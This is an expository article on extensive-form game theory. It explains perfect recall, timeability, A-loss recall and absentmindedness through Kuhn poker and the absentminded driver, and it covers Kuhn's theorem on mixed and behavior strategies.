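# Perfect Recall and Timeability in Extensive-Form Games

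## Game trees, information sets and strategies

An extensive-form game describes a strategic situation as a tree. At each branching point, one player, or chance, picks a move. Every path from the root ends in a leaf that lists what each player wins or loses. Markings on the tree show which points a player cannot tell apart on her turn. Economists use such trees to model auctions and negotiations, and much of the work on poker-playing programs starts from them.

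Some game trees fit the definition but cannot be played as drawn by people or programs with a memory and a clock. In some, a player has to forget what she knew a move earlier. In others, everyone's memory is intact, but the game only makes sense if no player can tell the time. Two conditions affect whether a tree can be played as drawn and whether a computer could find good strategies for it in reasonable time. Perfect recall requires that no player forget what she knew or did. Timeability requires that the moves can be scheduled on a clock without players learning anything extra from the time.

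Perfect recall has received more attention than timeability, largely because it makes games easier to solve. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit it with making efficient solution possible when two players have exactly opposed interests. Without it, the same task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general algorithm. In *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2018) suspected that many researchers assume any finite tree with perfect recall can be played in principle, and proved that this is false when the players have a sense of time.

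### Kuhn poker as a tree

The standard small example is Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950. Farina (2024) gives the rules in his MIT lecture notes, *Foundations of extensive-form games*. Two players each put an ante of $1 in the pot. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives each player one card, face down. Player 1 then either checks (adds no money) or bets $1. If she bets, player 2 folds or calls. If she checks, player 2 can either check, which ends the hand, or bet $1, in which case player 1 folds or calls. Unless somebody folds, the higher card wins.

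The nodes of the tree are its *histories*: a node and the list of moves leading to it amount to the same thing. "Queen to player 1, king to player 2, check, bet" is a history at which player 1 has to act. The root is a *chance node*, where the dealer picks one of six deals with probability 1/6 each. Below each deal sit four decision nodes and five leaves, so the whole tree has 24 decision nodes and 30 leaves. The payoffs to player 1, in dollars, are these:

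| Moves after the deal | Player 1 has the higher card | Player 1 has the lower card |
|---|---|---|
| check, check | +1 | −1 |
| check, bet, fold | −1 | −1 |
| check, bet, call | +2 | −2 |
| bet, fold | +1 | +1 |
| bet, call | +2 | −2 |

Player 2 receives the same amounts with the sign reversed. A game whose payoffs add up to zero at every leaf is *zero-sum*.

An *information set* is a set of one player's nodes that she cannot tell apart when she moves. Player 1 with a queen does not know whether her opponent holds the jack or the king, so her two opening nodes with a queen form one information set. Each player has six information sets, one for each combination of her own card and the betting so far, and each set contains two nodes.

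Changing what the players see changes the information sets but not the tree. Farina illustrates this with three variants. If the dealer shows player 1 both cards, each of her twelve nodes becomes its own set. If player 2 may not look at his own card, his twelve nodes form two sets of six, because he knows only whether player 1 checked or bet. If player 1 may look at her card only after checking, her six opening nodes form a single set, while her later nodes are still grouped by card.

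A player's *sequence* at a node is the ordered list of her own information sets and actions on the path to that node. When player 1 holds a queen and faces a bet, her sequence has one entry, the opening information set for the queen with the action "check". This sequence is the same whether player 2 has the jack or the king. Each player has thirteen sequences, including the empty one.

A game has *perfect information* if every player sees every earlier move, including the dealer's, so that each information set contains a single node. Chess is an example. A game has *perfect recall* if every player remembers everything she herself has seen and done. Every game with perfect information has perfect recall, but so do many games with hidden cards. Kuhn poker, for example, has perfect recall without perfect information, since neither player ever loses track of a card or bet she has seen.

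### Strategies and what they earn

A *pure strategy* specifies one action for each of a player's information sets. Player 1 has six sets with two actions each and therefore 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Some of these differ only at information sets that they prevent her from reaching. For example, if she always bets with the king, it makes no difference what she would have done with a king after checking. Merging such duplicates leaves 27 strategies, because for each card she either bets, checks and folds to a bet, or checks and calls a bet.

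A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over plans, from which the player draws one plan before the deal and sticks to it. In a *behavior strategy*, the player instead randomizes independently at each information set. Suppose player 1 always opens with a check, folds the jack and calls with the king. With the queen she wants to call one time in three. She can draw one of two complete plans before the game, calling with the queen in one (probability 1/3) and folding it in the other (probability 2/3). Or she can wait until she holds a queen and faces a bet, and roll a die then. Her opponent could not tell the two methods apart. The second method needs only six numbers, one per information set, while a general mixed strategy spreads probability over 64 plans, and in a large game this difference determines whether a strategy fits in a computer's memory.

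To get the *expected payoff* of player 1, weight the payoff at each leaf by the chance of ending there:

U₁ = Σ p(z) · x₁(z) · x₂(z) · u₁(z), summed over all leaves z.

Here u₁(z) is player 1's payoff at the leaf z, p(z) is the probability that the dealer makes the choices on the path to z, and x₁(z) and x₂(z) are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 make their own choices on that path. At one leaf, player 1 has the queen, player 2 has the jack, and the moves are check, bet, call. If player 1 always checks the queen and calls a bet with it one time in three, and player 2 bets the jack one time in three, the leaf has probability 1/6 · 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/54. Its payoff is +2, so it contributes 1/27 of a dollar to player 1's expected payoff.

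A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by changing only her own. Player 2 has exactly one equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, and the encyclopedia article *Kuhn poker* lists it. With the king he always bets or calls. With the queen he checks when he can and calls a bet with probability 1/3. With the jack he never calls, but after a check he bluffs with probability 1/3. Against this strategy player 1 can expect the following, averaged over the two cards he might hold:

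| Player 1's card | Bet | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

The best she can do against him is −1 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the most she can average is −1/18 of a dollar per hand.

Player 1 can also limit her expected loss to 1/18 by playing the strategy described above, in which she always checks, folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen one time in three. Player 2's best replies then give her an average payoff of +1 when he holds the jack, 0 when he holds the queen and −7/6 when he holds the king, which again averages −1/18. A player's *maxmin value* is the largest expected payoff she can guarantee against every possible opponent, and for player 1 it is −1/18. Neither player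 can do better against the other's strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this coincidence is general. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee with mixed strategies equals the least to which the other can hold her. "Solving" such a game therefore usually means finding maxmin strategies, which need not be unique. According to *α-Rank*, a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, player 1's equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker form a continuum with a single parameter γ, the probability that she bets with the king. She has to bet with the jack with probability γ/3 and call with the queen with probability (1 + γ)/3. The strategy above is the case γ = 0.

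### What the grouping of nodes permits

All nodes in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use her available actions to distinguish between them. Some textbooks also require that no path pass through the same set twice. The definition otherwise allows any grouping of a player's nodes, even if no person could lack information in that way.

If we merge the three information sets in Kuhn poker where player 1 faces a bet after checking, the result is still a valid extensive-form game, because all six nodes offer "fold" and "call". But player 1 saw her card before she checked and must now decide whether to call without knowing what it is, so a person could play this game only by forgetting her card.

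*Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2021) gives a more everyday example with one player. Alice leaves the house, either locking the door or not, and soon forgets which she did. She can then go back and check or carry on. This decision has a single information set, which contains both the history in which she locked the door and the one in which she didn't. She lacks the information because she forgot it, not because the rules hid her action from her.

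Battigalli and Generoso argue that information sets mix what the rules reveal to a player with what that player remembers. In online chess, the log of moves stays on the screen, so even a forgetful player can look up the whole game. In blind chess, a player learns only the latest move and must remember the rest. Only a player with a good memory ends up equally well informed in both. Kuhn described perfect recall as a matter of what the rules allow a player to remember, but Battigalli and Generoso reasonably object that rules can hardly stop anyone from remembering. They would have the description of a game list only the messages that reach each player, with memory added separately. If the players then remember everything, the resulting information sets always satisfy perfect recall.

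Even in a game with perfect recall, the timing of moves can give players information that their information sets exclude. In the motivating example of Jakobsen and colleagues, a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in her turn guesses whether she was the first to move, and wins 1 if she is right and 0 if not. Each has one information set, containing the node where she moves first and the node where she moves second, so any strategy has an expected payoff of exactly 1/2. The game has perfect recall because each player moves only once. But suppose the first player moves at one o'clock and the second at two, and both know the schedule. Each can then tell from a clock whether she is first, so the game they are playing differs from the one in the tree and lets each of them win 1 every time.

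Kuhn poker does not have this problem. Player 1's opening nodes all come one move after the root, player 2's nodes two moves after, and player 1's second decisions three moves after. A dealer could therefore signal each time a move was made without giving either player new information.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how seriously to take the unplayable trees. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019), Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues hold that no real game against people can force its players to forget or keep them from tracking time, and they call games free of both features "well-behaved". Jakobsen and colleagues go further about time, arguing that a tree whose information sets have no chronological order cannot model any real strategic situation. Programs, however, can be made to forget. Organizers of matches between poker programs have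 wiped the programs' memories and dealt the same hands again with the seats swapped to reduce the role of luck, which would be impossible with human players. The result on time also assumes that the players can sense time passing.

Games with forgetting are also useful even if nobody plays them. For example, Carminati and colleagues treat a team, such as two bridge partners who cannot show each other their cards, as a single player who forgets one hand when she plays the other.

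### From stages to trees

According to Kuhn's Princeton lectures, published as *Lectures on the Theory of Games* (2003), von Neumann posed the central problem of game theory in Göttingen in 1926: if several people play a given game, how must each of them play to get the most favorable result? Kuhn dates the birth of the theory to von Neumann's 1928 paper and its full growth to the 1944 book that von Neumann wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He also distinguishes a *move*, the occasion for choosing, from the *choice* made there. In a game tree, nodes represent moves and edges represent choices.

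Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) described games by stages. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2003), in *Trees and Decisions*, point out that the 1944 book's second chapter requires every node in an information set to have the same number of predecessors. A player who knows which information set she is in therefore knows how many moves have been made. Later authors mostly dropped this requirement, and Kuhn's tree of 1953, the form in general use today, does not include it.

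Kuhn's form therefore admits games that the 1944 definition excluded because their moves have no common order. In the coin game, for example, each player's information set has a node one move below the root and another two moves below it, which the 1944 definition forbids. But that definition also excluded games whose moves can easily be put in order. In Selten's horse, a well-known example, Ann can pass the move directly to Chloe or to Bob, who may then pass it to Chloe. When Chloe moves, she does not know which happened, so her information set contains one node after a single move and another after two. Battigalli and Generoso add a dummy move, a pause after Ann passes directly to Chloe, so that Chloe always acts third.

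No number of added pauses can make the coin game timeable, because player 1's information set has to come before player 2's if the coin falls one way and after it if the coin falls the other way.

The equal-count rule is also connected to what players remember between their turns. The usual tree specifies a player's information only where she acts. In *Synchronic Information, Knowledge and Common Knowledge in Extensive Games*, Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) wanted to specify it at every node, so they considered only the games of the 1944 definition, with perfect recall added. *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* later explained this restriction. It shows that information sets can be extended to all nodes, with each player always remembering what she knew earlier, exactly when the game obeys the equal-count rule and the players remember what they knew at their own earlier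 decisions. Selten's horse without the pause fails this test. If, after Ann passed the move to Bob, somebody told Chloe that Ann had moved and told Chloe to wait, Chloe would have to forget having waited by the time her own turn came.

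## Perfect recall and the kinds of forgetting

A game has perfect recall if, for every player i and any two nodes h and h′ in one of her information sets,

seqᵢ(h) = seqᵢ(h′).

Here seqᵢ(h) is player i's sequence at h. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines the condition this way. If the sequences at two nodes differed, a player who remembered her own past could tell the nodes apart, so they would not belong in one information set.

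A player's sequence contains nothing about other players' moves. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out, she can therefore have perfect recall and still be unable to tell some nodes apart. In the coin game, for example, each player's sequence is empty at both of her nodes.

Some forgetting does not appear in the game tree. Suppose a dealer shows player 2 a card and takes it back, and player 2 forgets it before he has to act. He has no information set when he sees the card, so the tree is the same as if he had never seen it.

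The sequence has to list information sets as well as actions. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) record only actions, but they first require that no two information sets share an action label, so that each label identifies where the player used it. Without that requirement, comparing actions alone can give the wrong result. In the version of Kuhn poker where player 1 forgets her card after checking, her only earlier action is "check" at all six nodes where she faces a bet, so this comparison would wrongly classify the game as having perfect recall. Once information sets are included, her records are "jack, check", "queen, check" and "king, check". These differ, so the game does not have perfect recall.

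### Three definitions that agree

Kuhn's 1953 definition uses strategies instead of sequences. A node is *possible* under a player's pure strategy if play can reach it when she follows that strategy and everybody else moves suitably. An information set is *relevant* under the strategy if at least one of its nodes is possible. The player has perfect recall if, whenever one of her information sets is relevant under one of her pure strategies, all its nodes are possible under that strategy. Alice, who forgets whether she locked her door, fails this test. If her strategy is to lock it, her later information set is relevant, but the node in that set where she left the door unlocked is not possible.

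Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* quotes Kuhn as saying that the rules allow each player to "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices".

In 1975, Reinhard Selten defined perfect recall in terms of predecessors. If a player reaches one node in information set I after taking action a at information set J, she must have taken a at J on the way to every other node in I. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, extend this definition to players who may be unaware of some available moves, and prove that it is still equivalent to requiring equal sequences.

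For ordinary finite games, there is a short proof that all three definitions agree. We assume, as Kuhn did, that no path meets an information set twice and that every information set offers at least two actions.

- **Equal sequences imply Kuhn's condition.** A node is possible under a strategy exactly when the strategy prescribes every action in the player's sequence there. Nodes with equal sequences are therefore possible under the same strategies, so if one node of an information set is possible, all of them are.
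- **Kuhn's condition implies Selten's.** Suppose the player reaches x in I after taking a at J, but reaches y in I without having done so. Pick a strategy that follows the path to y. If that path goes through J, the strategy takes some action other than a there. If the path misses J, let the strategy prescribe another action at J anyway. It can then reach y but not x, which Kuhn's condition forbids.
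- **Selten's condition implies equal sequences.** Applied in both directions, it gives the paths to x and y the same pairs of information set and action, so only the order could differ. Say the path to x meets J before K, and the path to y meets K before J. Since one node in K comes after J, all of them do, including the one on the path to y. That path would then meet J twice, contrary to the assumption.

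Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the definitions are also equivalent in games that never end or that offer a continuum of actions. One of these definitions, by Andrés Perea, ignores order and compares only the collections of choices. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) likewise compares pairs of information set and action.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add their own definition, which identifies each choice with the set of outcomes that remain possible after it. A player has perfect recall exactly when, for any two of her choices, either the two sets share no outcomes or one contains the other. In Kuhn poker, six of the 30 leaves remain possible after player 1 checks with the queen, and two of those six remain possible if she then calls. If she forgets her card, the single choice "call" covers six leaves, one for each deal. Only two of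 them follow a check with the queen, so the two choices overlap without either containing the other.

### Path recall

Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, introduced a related condition for an algorithm that computes a player's best reply. A player has *path recall* if the paths to any two nodes in one of her information sets go through the same nodes where somebody else moves and the same other information sets of hers.

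Neither perfect recall nor path recall implies the other, as Noarov and colleagues show with a pair of small games. The example of Alice and her door also shows that a player can have path recall without perfect recall. She has path recall because both nodes of her later information set follow the same earlier information set and nobody else moves. She lacks perfect recall because she reached those nodes by different actions. For the opposite case, suppose a coin flip decides whether player 1 moves immediately or after player 2, and player 1 doesn't learn the result. She has perfect recall because she moves only once, but she lacks path recall because player 2's node is on the path to some of her nodes and not to others.

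If a player has both, the nodes in each of her information sets all directly follow either a single node of somebody else or a single action at one of her own information sets. The algorithm can therefore work from the leaves to the root without splitting an information set.

Path recall limits how much the other players and the dealer can hide from a player, so it has less to do with memory than its name suggests. Both players in Kuhn poker lack it. For example, when player 1 holds a queen and faces a bet, she cannot tell which of two nodes of player 2 she has come through. Computing a best reply quickly does not require path recall. Against opponents with fixed strategies, a player in effect faces a one-player game, and Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, notes that dynamic programming easily solves one-player games with perfect recall.

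### Degrees of forgetting

A player has *A-loss recall* if any two nodes u and v in one of her information sets satisfy one of two conditions. Either her sequences at u and v are equal, or they have the form

seq(u) = s, (J, a), … and seq(v) = s, (J, b), … with a ≠ b,

where s is a shared beginning, possibly empty. Where the sequences first differ, they must name the same information set with different actions. The player remembers having made a choice at J and has forgotten what she chose.

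A player is *absentminded* if some path passes through one of her information sets twice. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) proposes the name "Heraclitus property" for the absence of such paths, presumably after the philosopher's remark that one cannot step into the same river twice.

Perfect recall implies A-loss recall, since equal sequences satisfy the first of its two conditions. A-loss recall rules out absentmindedness. Suppose a path met an information set at u and again at v. The player's sequence at u would then be the beginning of her longer sequence at v. The two would be unequal but would not at any point show different actions at the same information set, so the player would not have A-loss recall.

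Neither implication holds in reverse. Alice has A-loss recall but not perfect recall, because she forgets only her own action. Her sequences at the two later nodes are "door, lock" and "door, leave unlocked".

The version of Kuhn poker with the forgotten card has no absentmindedness but lacks A-loss recall. Player 1 forgets a chance event that she once observed. Her sequences begin at different information sets, one for the jack and one for the queen, so the loss of recall can't be traced to her forgetting one of her own actions.

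The standard example of absentmindedness, from a paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, is a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Both exits are therefore in one information set, and the path on which he drives past the first exit goes through that set twice. A pure strategy makes him leave at the first exit or at neither, so no pure strategy takes him home.

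Some players lose track of order without being absentminded. Suppose a researcher gives a volunteer questionnaires A and B in random order, and while she fills in one she cannot remember whether she has done the other. Her information set for A contains a node where she has done nothing and other nodes where she has finished B. She never meets the same information set twice, but she lacks A-loss recall, because her sequence of past actions is empty at the first node and not at the others. Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, lists a consistent ordering of a player's information sets as one of three parts of perfect recall. The other two are that players do not forget what they knew or what they did.

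| Tree | Sequences at two nodes of one information set | Strongest condition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | "queen, check" and "queen, check" | Perfect recall |
| Alice's door | "door, lock" and "door, leave unlocked" | A-loss recall |
| Kuhn poker with the card forgotten | "jack, check" and "queen, check" | No absentmindedness |
| Two questionnaires | empty and "B, answer" | No absentmindedness |
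| Driver | empty and "exit, drive on" | None of these |

A-loss recall is a mild defect because a player can often work out a forgotten action from her own plan. If Alice knows that she always locks the door, she does not need to remember locking it this morning. The same reasoning works in every game with A-loss recall. When two nodes of an information set have different sequences, reaching them takes different actions at some earlier information set, and a pure strategy prescribes only one of those actions. So all the nodes in the set that her strategy lets her reach have the same sequence. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994), studies the information a player gets from knowing her strategy. This information does not help a poker player who has forgotten her card, since she cannot work out what she holds from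 knowing that she always checks.

Giving a player more information can destroy A-loss recall. Gimbert and colleagues describe a team of two partners and treat it as one player. A die shows 0, 1 or 2, and then each partner in turn picks heads or tails. They win if the number is even and their picks match, or if it is odd and their picks differ. If neither partner observes anything, the team has A-loss recall, because when the second partner moves, the team has forgotten only the first partner's pick. If the first partner can see whether the die shows 2, she has two information sets instead of one, and the second partner does not know which of them she was in, so A-loss recall fails. It still fails if he can also see her pick. Each change gives the team more information, but the partners can win at most two times in three in all three versions.

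Gimbert and colleagues also prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, although the equivalent game may be exponentially larger. So any forgetting short of absentmindedness can be described as players forgetting their own actions.

### Testing a tree

A program can test for perfect recall in one walk through the tree.

1. Start at the root with an empty sequence for every player, and explore the branches one after another.
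2. On reaching a node where player i moves, look up its information set I. If I has no stored sequence yet, store the player's current one. Otherwise compare the two. If they differ, player i lacks perfect recall.
3. On following an action a from that node, add the pair (I, a) to player i's sequence, and remove it again on the way back.

The program only has to compare the last pair in each sequence. Suppose that within every information set all nodes have the same last pair, or all have none. If two nodes in the same set have the last pair (J, a), the player reached both from nodes in J. Those earlier nodes also share their last pair, and so on back to the start, so the complete sequences agree. The test therefore makes at most one comparison per node, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

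In Kuhn poker, each of the 12 information sets has two nodes. The walk stores a sequence at the first and compares it with the sequence at the second. For example, with the deal queen–jack, it stores "queen, check" at the information set where player 1 faces a bet. With queen–king, it reaches the same information set and finds the same sequence. All 12 comparisons match, so the game passes.

If we merge the three information sets where player 1 faces a bet, the game fails the test for perfect recall. With the deal jack–queen, the walk stores "jack, check" at the merged set, and it gets the same pair with jack–king. With queen–jack it gets "queen, check", which differs from the stored pair, so the walk can stop.

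Checking the weaker conditions takes a little more work. To detect absentmindedness, the program checks at each node whether the current information set already appears in the player's sequence. To check A-loss recall, it must store whole sequences and find where each pair in the same information set first differs.

### What does an information set describe?

Theorists agree on these definitions, but they disagree about what a tree with forgetting describes.

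Many theorists take information sets as part of the rules and assume that a rational player remembers whatever the rules let her observe. On this view, if a tree puts two nodes in one information set although her own past differs between them, she will tell them apart anyway, so the tree is misdrawn. Etessami reports that Selten wanted to reject noncooperative games without perfect recall as misspecified models. Battigalli (1997) says that theorists regard perfect recall as a rationality assumption, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger consider it mandatory for the same reason.

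Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's formalism cannot represent the absentminded driver. They identify a choice with the outcomes it leaves open, and require that different choices at one information set have no outcome in common. The driver can leave at the first exit, at the second, or at neither. His choice "exit" includes leaving at the first and leaving at the second. His choice "drive on" also includes leaving at the second, since he can still do that after passing the first. The two choices therefore overlap, which violates the requirement. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger defend the requirement by asking why a player should regard an outcome as possible if he can prevent it.

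Ritzberger concludes in *Perfect Recall* that rationality does not imply the ordering of a player's information sets, which is part of perfect recall. One can argue that a rational player must have perfect recall only if the information sets are already ordered.

Battigalli and Generoso object to mixing rules and memory, which happens even in games with perfect recall. In one of their examples, Chloe passes the move to Ann or Bob, who goes left or right, and then Dave moves. Dave knows the direction but not who chose it. The tree is the same whether the rules hid the name from him or he saw it and forgot.

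Other researchers want games that can represent forgetting because real agents forget. Halpern and Pass doubt that people show perfect recall in games even modestly longer than the usual two or three moves. Designers of poker programs deliberately make players forget. Gimbert and colleagues explain that a simplified game with perfect recall has to keep every distinction a player has observed, relevant or not, and that simplifications with forgetting have outperformed those with perfect recall.

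Battigalli and Generoso give this approach a formal basis. They describe a player's memory separately, and this description determines which records of messages and actions she considers possible afterwards. If a player receives the signals 0, 0 and 1 and remembers only the latest signal and the number of signals, she considers four records possible, all of length three and ending in 1. If she also forgets the number of signals, she considers seven records possible.

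They apply the same method to the driver. At each exit he receives the message "You are at a crossing". His complete record would contain one such message at the first exit and two at the second, so the rules give him enough information to tell the exits apart. He confuses them because he retains only the latest message. Battigalli and Generoso prove that any collection of information sets can arise from some combination of messages and memory, so absentmindedness need not be a mistake in how the game is drawn.

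But if forgetting is treated as a limit of the agent, the tree does not specify whether the driver remembers the plan he made before setting out, or whether he may change it at an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, argue that the analysis depends on how one interprets his information sets and strategies, including what he believes at an exit and whether he sticks to his plan. Information sets in an ordinary game tree also cannot represent every memory failure. A player who is sure that she checked when in fact she bet has ruled out the node she is at, whereas an information set always contains the true node. Battigalli and Generoso's framework can represent this kind of mistake.

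A forgetful player can also represent a team of partners, as in the bridge and die examples. The partners share a payoff and can agree on a plan beforehand, but they cannot talk during the game. Under this interpretation, the player's forgetfulness does not imply irrationality, since each partner remembers everything he or she has observed.

The team has to choose its plan jointly, though. Suppose two partners pick A or B separately, and each receives 2 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and nothing otherwise. Both picking B is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, but a single player planning for both would pick A twice. Splitting a player into separate agents, one for each information set, can therefore change the Nash equilibria even in a game with perfect recall, as Etessami notes.

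The team interpretation also fails for the absentminded driver. If there were a different driver at each exit, the two could agree in advance that the first drives on and the second turns off. The absentminded driver cannot carry out that plan because he does not know which exit he has reached.

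## Mixed and behavior strategies with and without perfect recall

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in a finite game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an *equivalent* behavior strategy, and vice versa. Two strategies of a player are equivalent if they lead to each node with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

A player can turn a behavior strategy into a mixed one by drawing her action for each information set in advance instead of waiting until she gets there. The probability of a complete plan is then the product of the probabilities of its actions. Carminati and colleagues note that this works even without perfect recall, provided that the player is not absentminded. Turning a mixed strategy into a behavior strategy does require perfect recall.

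### From a mixed strategy to a behavior strategy

Let m be a mixed strategy. For a sequence s, let m(s) be the total weight m gives to the plans that take every action in s. The empty sequence has weight 1. If everyone else makes the moves that lead to a node h, the player reaches h with probability m(seq(h)).

With perfect recall, each information set I has a single sequence s(I) leading to it. Define

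b(a | I) = m(s(I), (I, a)) / m(s(I)).

The behavior strategy plays action a at information set I with probability equal to the mixed strategy's weight on plans that play the sequence to I and then a, divided by its weight on plans that play the sequence to I. Every plan picks exactly one action at I, so the probabilities of the actions there add up to 1. If the denominator is zero, the player never reaches I, and the behavior strategy can assign any probabilities there.

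To check that b is equivalent to m, take any leaf. Suppose the player's sequence there is (I₁, a₁), …, (Iₖ, aₖ), and write sⱼ for its first j entries. Under b, she makes all these choices with probability

b(a₁ | I₁) · b(a₂ | I₂) · … · b(aₖ | Iₖ) = m(s₁)/1 · m(s₂)/m(s₁) · … · m(sₖ)/m(sₖ₋₁) = m(sₖ).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the probability that m assigns to the same choices. If any weight is zero, the first zero weight makes its factor zero, and m(sₖ) is zero too.

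The proof uses perfect recall at the first equals sign. The denominator of b(aⱼ | Iⱼ) is the weight of the sequence to Iⱼ, and it cancels only if that sequence is the one on the path to this leaf. If a player can reach Iⱼ by two different sequences, she may need a different probability of aⱼ after each, but a behavior strategy allows only one.

Here is a conversion for player 1 in Kuhn poker, who draws one of three plans:

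| Weight | Opening move with any card | Reply to a bet after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Bet | Call with any card |
| 1/6 | Check | Fold the jack, call with the queen or king |
| 1/3 | Check | Fold the jack or queen, call with the king |

The plans that check with the queen have total weight 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, so under the behavior strategy the player checks the queen with probability 1/2. The plans that check and then call with the queen have weight 1/6, so after checking she calls a bet with probability (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. This probability is not 2/3, the total weight of the plans that include "call with the queen", because that total counts the first plan, under which she bets and never gets the chance to call. She therefore checks and then calls with probability 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6, the same as under the mixed strategy.

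The conversion discards some information. Under the mixed strategy, if she would bet with the jack, she would also bet with the king, whereas the two decisions are independent under the behavior strategy. Her opponent can't notice the difference, since she holds only one card per hand.

### Why the equivalence needs perfect recall

Alice's case illustrates the problem with imperfect recall, because she forgets whether she locked her door. Suppose she tosses a coin before leaving. If it lands heads, she locks the door and later carries on, but if it lands tails, she leaves it unlocked and later goes back to check.

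To copy this with a behavior strategy, she would have to lock the door with probability p and carry on with probability q. The mixed strategy never makes her lock the door and then go back, so p(1 − q) must be zero. Then either p = 0 and she never locks the door, or q = 1 and she never goes back. But the mixed strategy makes her lock the door half the time and go back half the time, so no behavior strategy can copy it.

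Kuhn proved that a similar example exists whenever perfect recall fails. Foo and Schipper point out that well-known textbooks, and even Kuhn's own lecture notes, prove only the other half of his theorem. The half they omit has a short proof for players who are not absentminded. If a player lacks perfect recall, Kuhn's definition gives an information set I and a plan under which one node x in I is possible and another node y in I is not. Let this plan choose action a at I. Let a second plan, under which y is possible, choose a different action b at I, and let the player use each plan with probability 1/2.

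Under this mixed strategy, the player never chooses a at y, because the first plan never reaches y and the second chooses b. An equivalent behavior strategy would have to make y possible, as the second plan does, and choose a at I with positive probability, as the first plan does. It would therefore sometimes choose a at y, which the mixed strategy never does.

Whether a forgetful player should be allowed mixed strategies depends on whether the player represents a single agent or a team. Alice can follow her mixed strategy only if she remembers the coin toss. *Imperfect-Recall Games* therefore excludes mixed strategies, which would give a forgetful agent a form of memory. Carminati and colleagues use them because they study teams, which can randomly choose a joint plan before the game.

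In a one-player game, the player gains nothing from mixed strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of pure-strategy payoffs and can't exceed the best of them. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with showing in 1957 that, without absentmindedness, some pure strategy also earns her at least as much as any behavior strategy. Her expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities at each information set, so she can switch to the best action at one set after another without lowering her payoff.

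### The absentminded driver

Randomizing can help an absentminded player even when he has no opponent. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver plans his trip before setting out, knowing he won't be able to tell two exits apart. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1).

He has two pure strategies. Always exiting gives him 0, and always driving on gives him 1. A mixed strategy averages these, so it also gives him at most 1. But suppose he randomizes afresh at each exit and drives on with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

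4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives him 5/4. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

No mixed strategy can match this. Kuhn's equivalence also fails in the other direction. If the driver tosses a coin in the bar to choose between his two pure strategies, he takes the first exit half the time, ends up at the motel half the time, and never gets home. Any behavior strategy that gives him some chance of taking the first exit and some chance of ending up at the motel also gives him some chance of getting home.

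Piccione and Rubinstein prove that any one-player tree with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomizing strictly better than every pure strategy. One such assignment gives a payoff of 1 at a leaf that the player can reach only by taking different actions on two visits to the same information set, and 0 at every other leaf. Every pure strategy then earns 0, but a player who randomizes at every information set sometimes earns 1.

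### Should the driver change his plan?

Everyone agrees on the best plan for the driver to make in the bar. The puzzle is whether he should still follow it when he reaches an exit.

Suppose first that he cannot randomize, so he has decided to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, while his plan is worth only 1. He wants to change it, even though his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. But a driver who changes his mind at exits would have left at the first one, so this must be the first exit, and he should drive on.

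Randomizing doesn't remove the puzzle. Under the best plan, he passes the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. If he weighs the two exits by how often he visits them, he should believe that he is at the first with probability α = 3/5. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the drive, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 3/5, keeping p = 2/3 gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.6, but switching to p = 1/3 gives 1.8. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9. That plan's expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from p = 2/3.

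The journal that published the example printed several replies alongside it. In one of them, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there. He should take his behavior at the other exit as given, since he can coordinate the two only before setting out.

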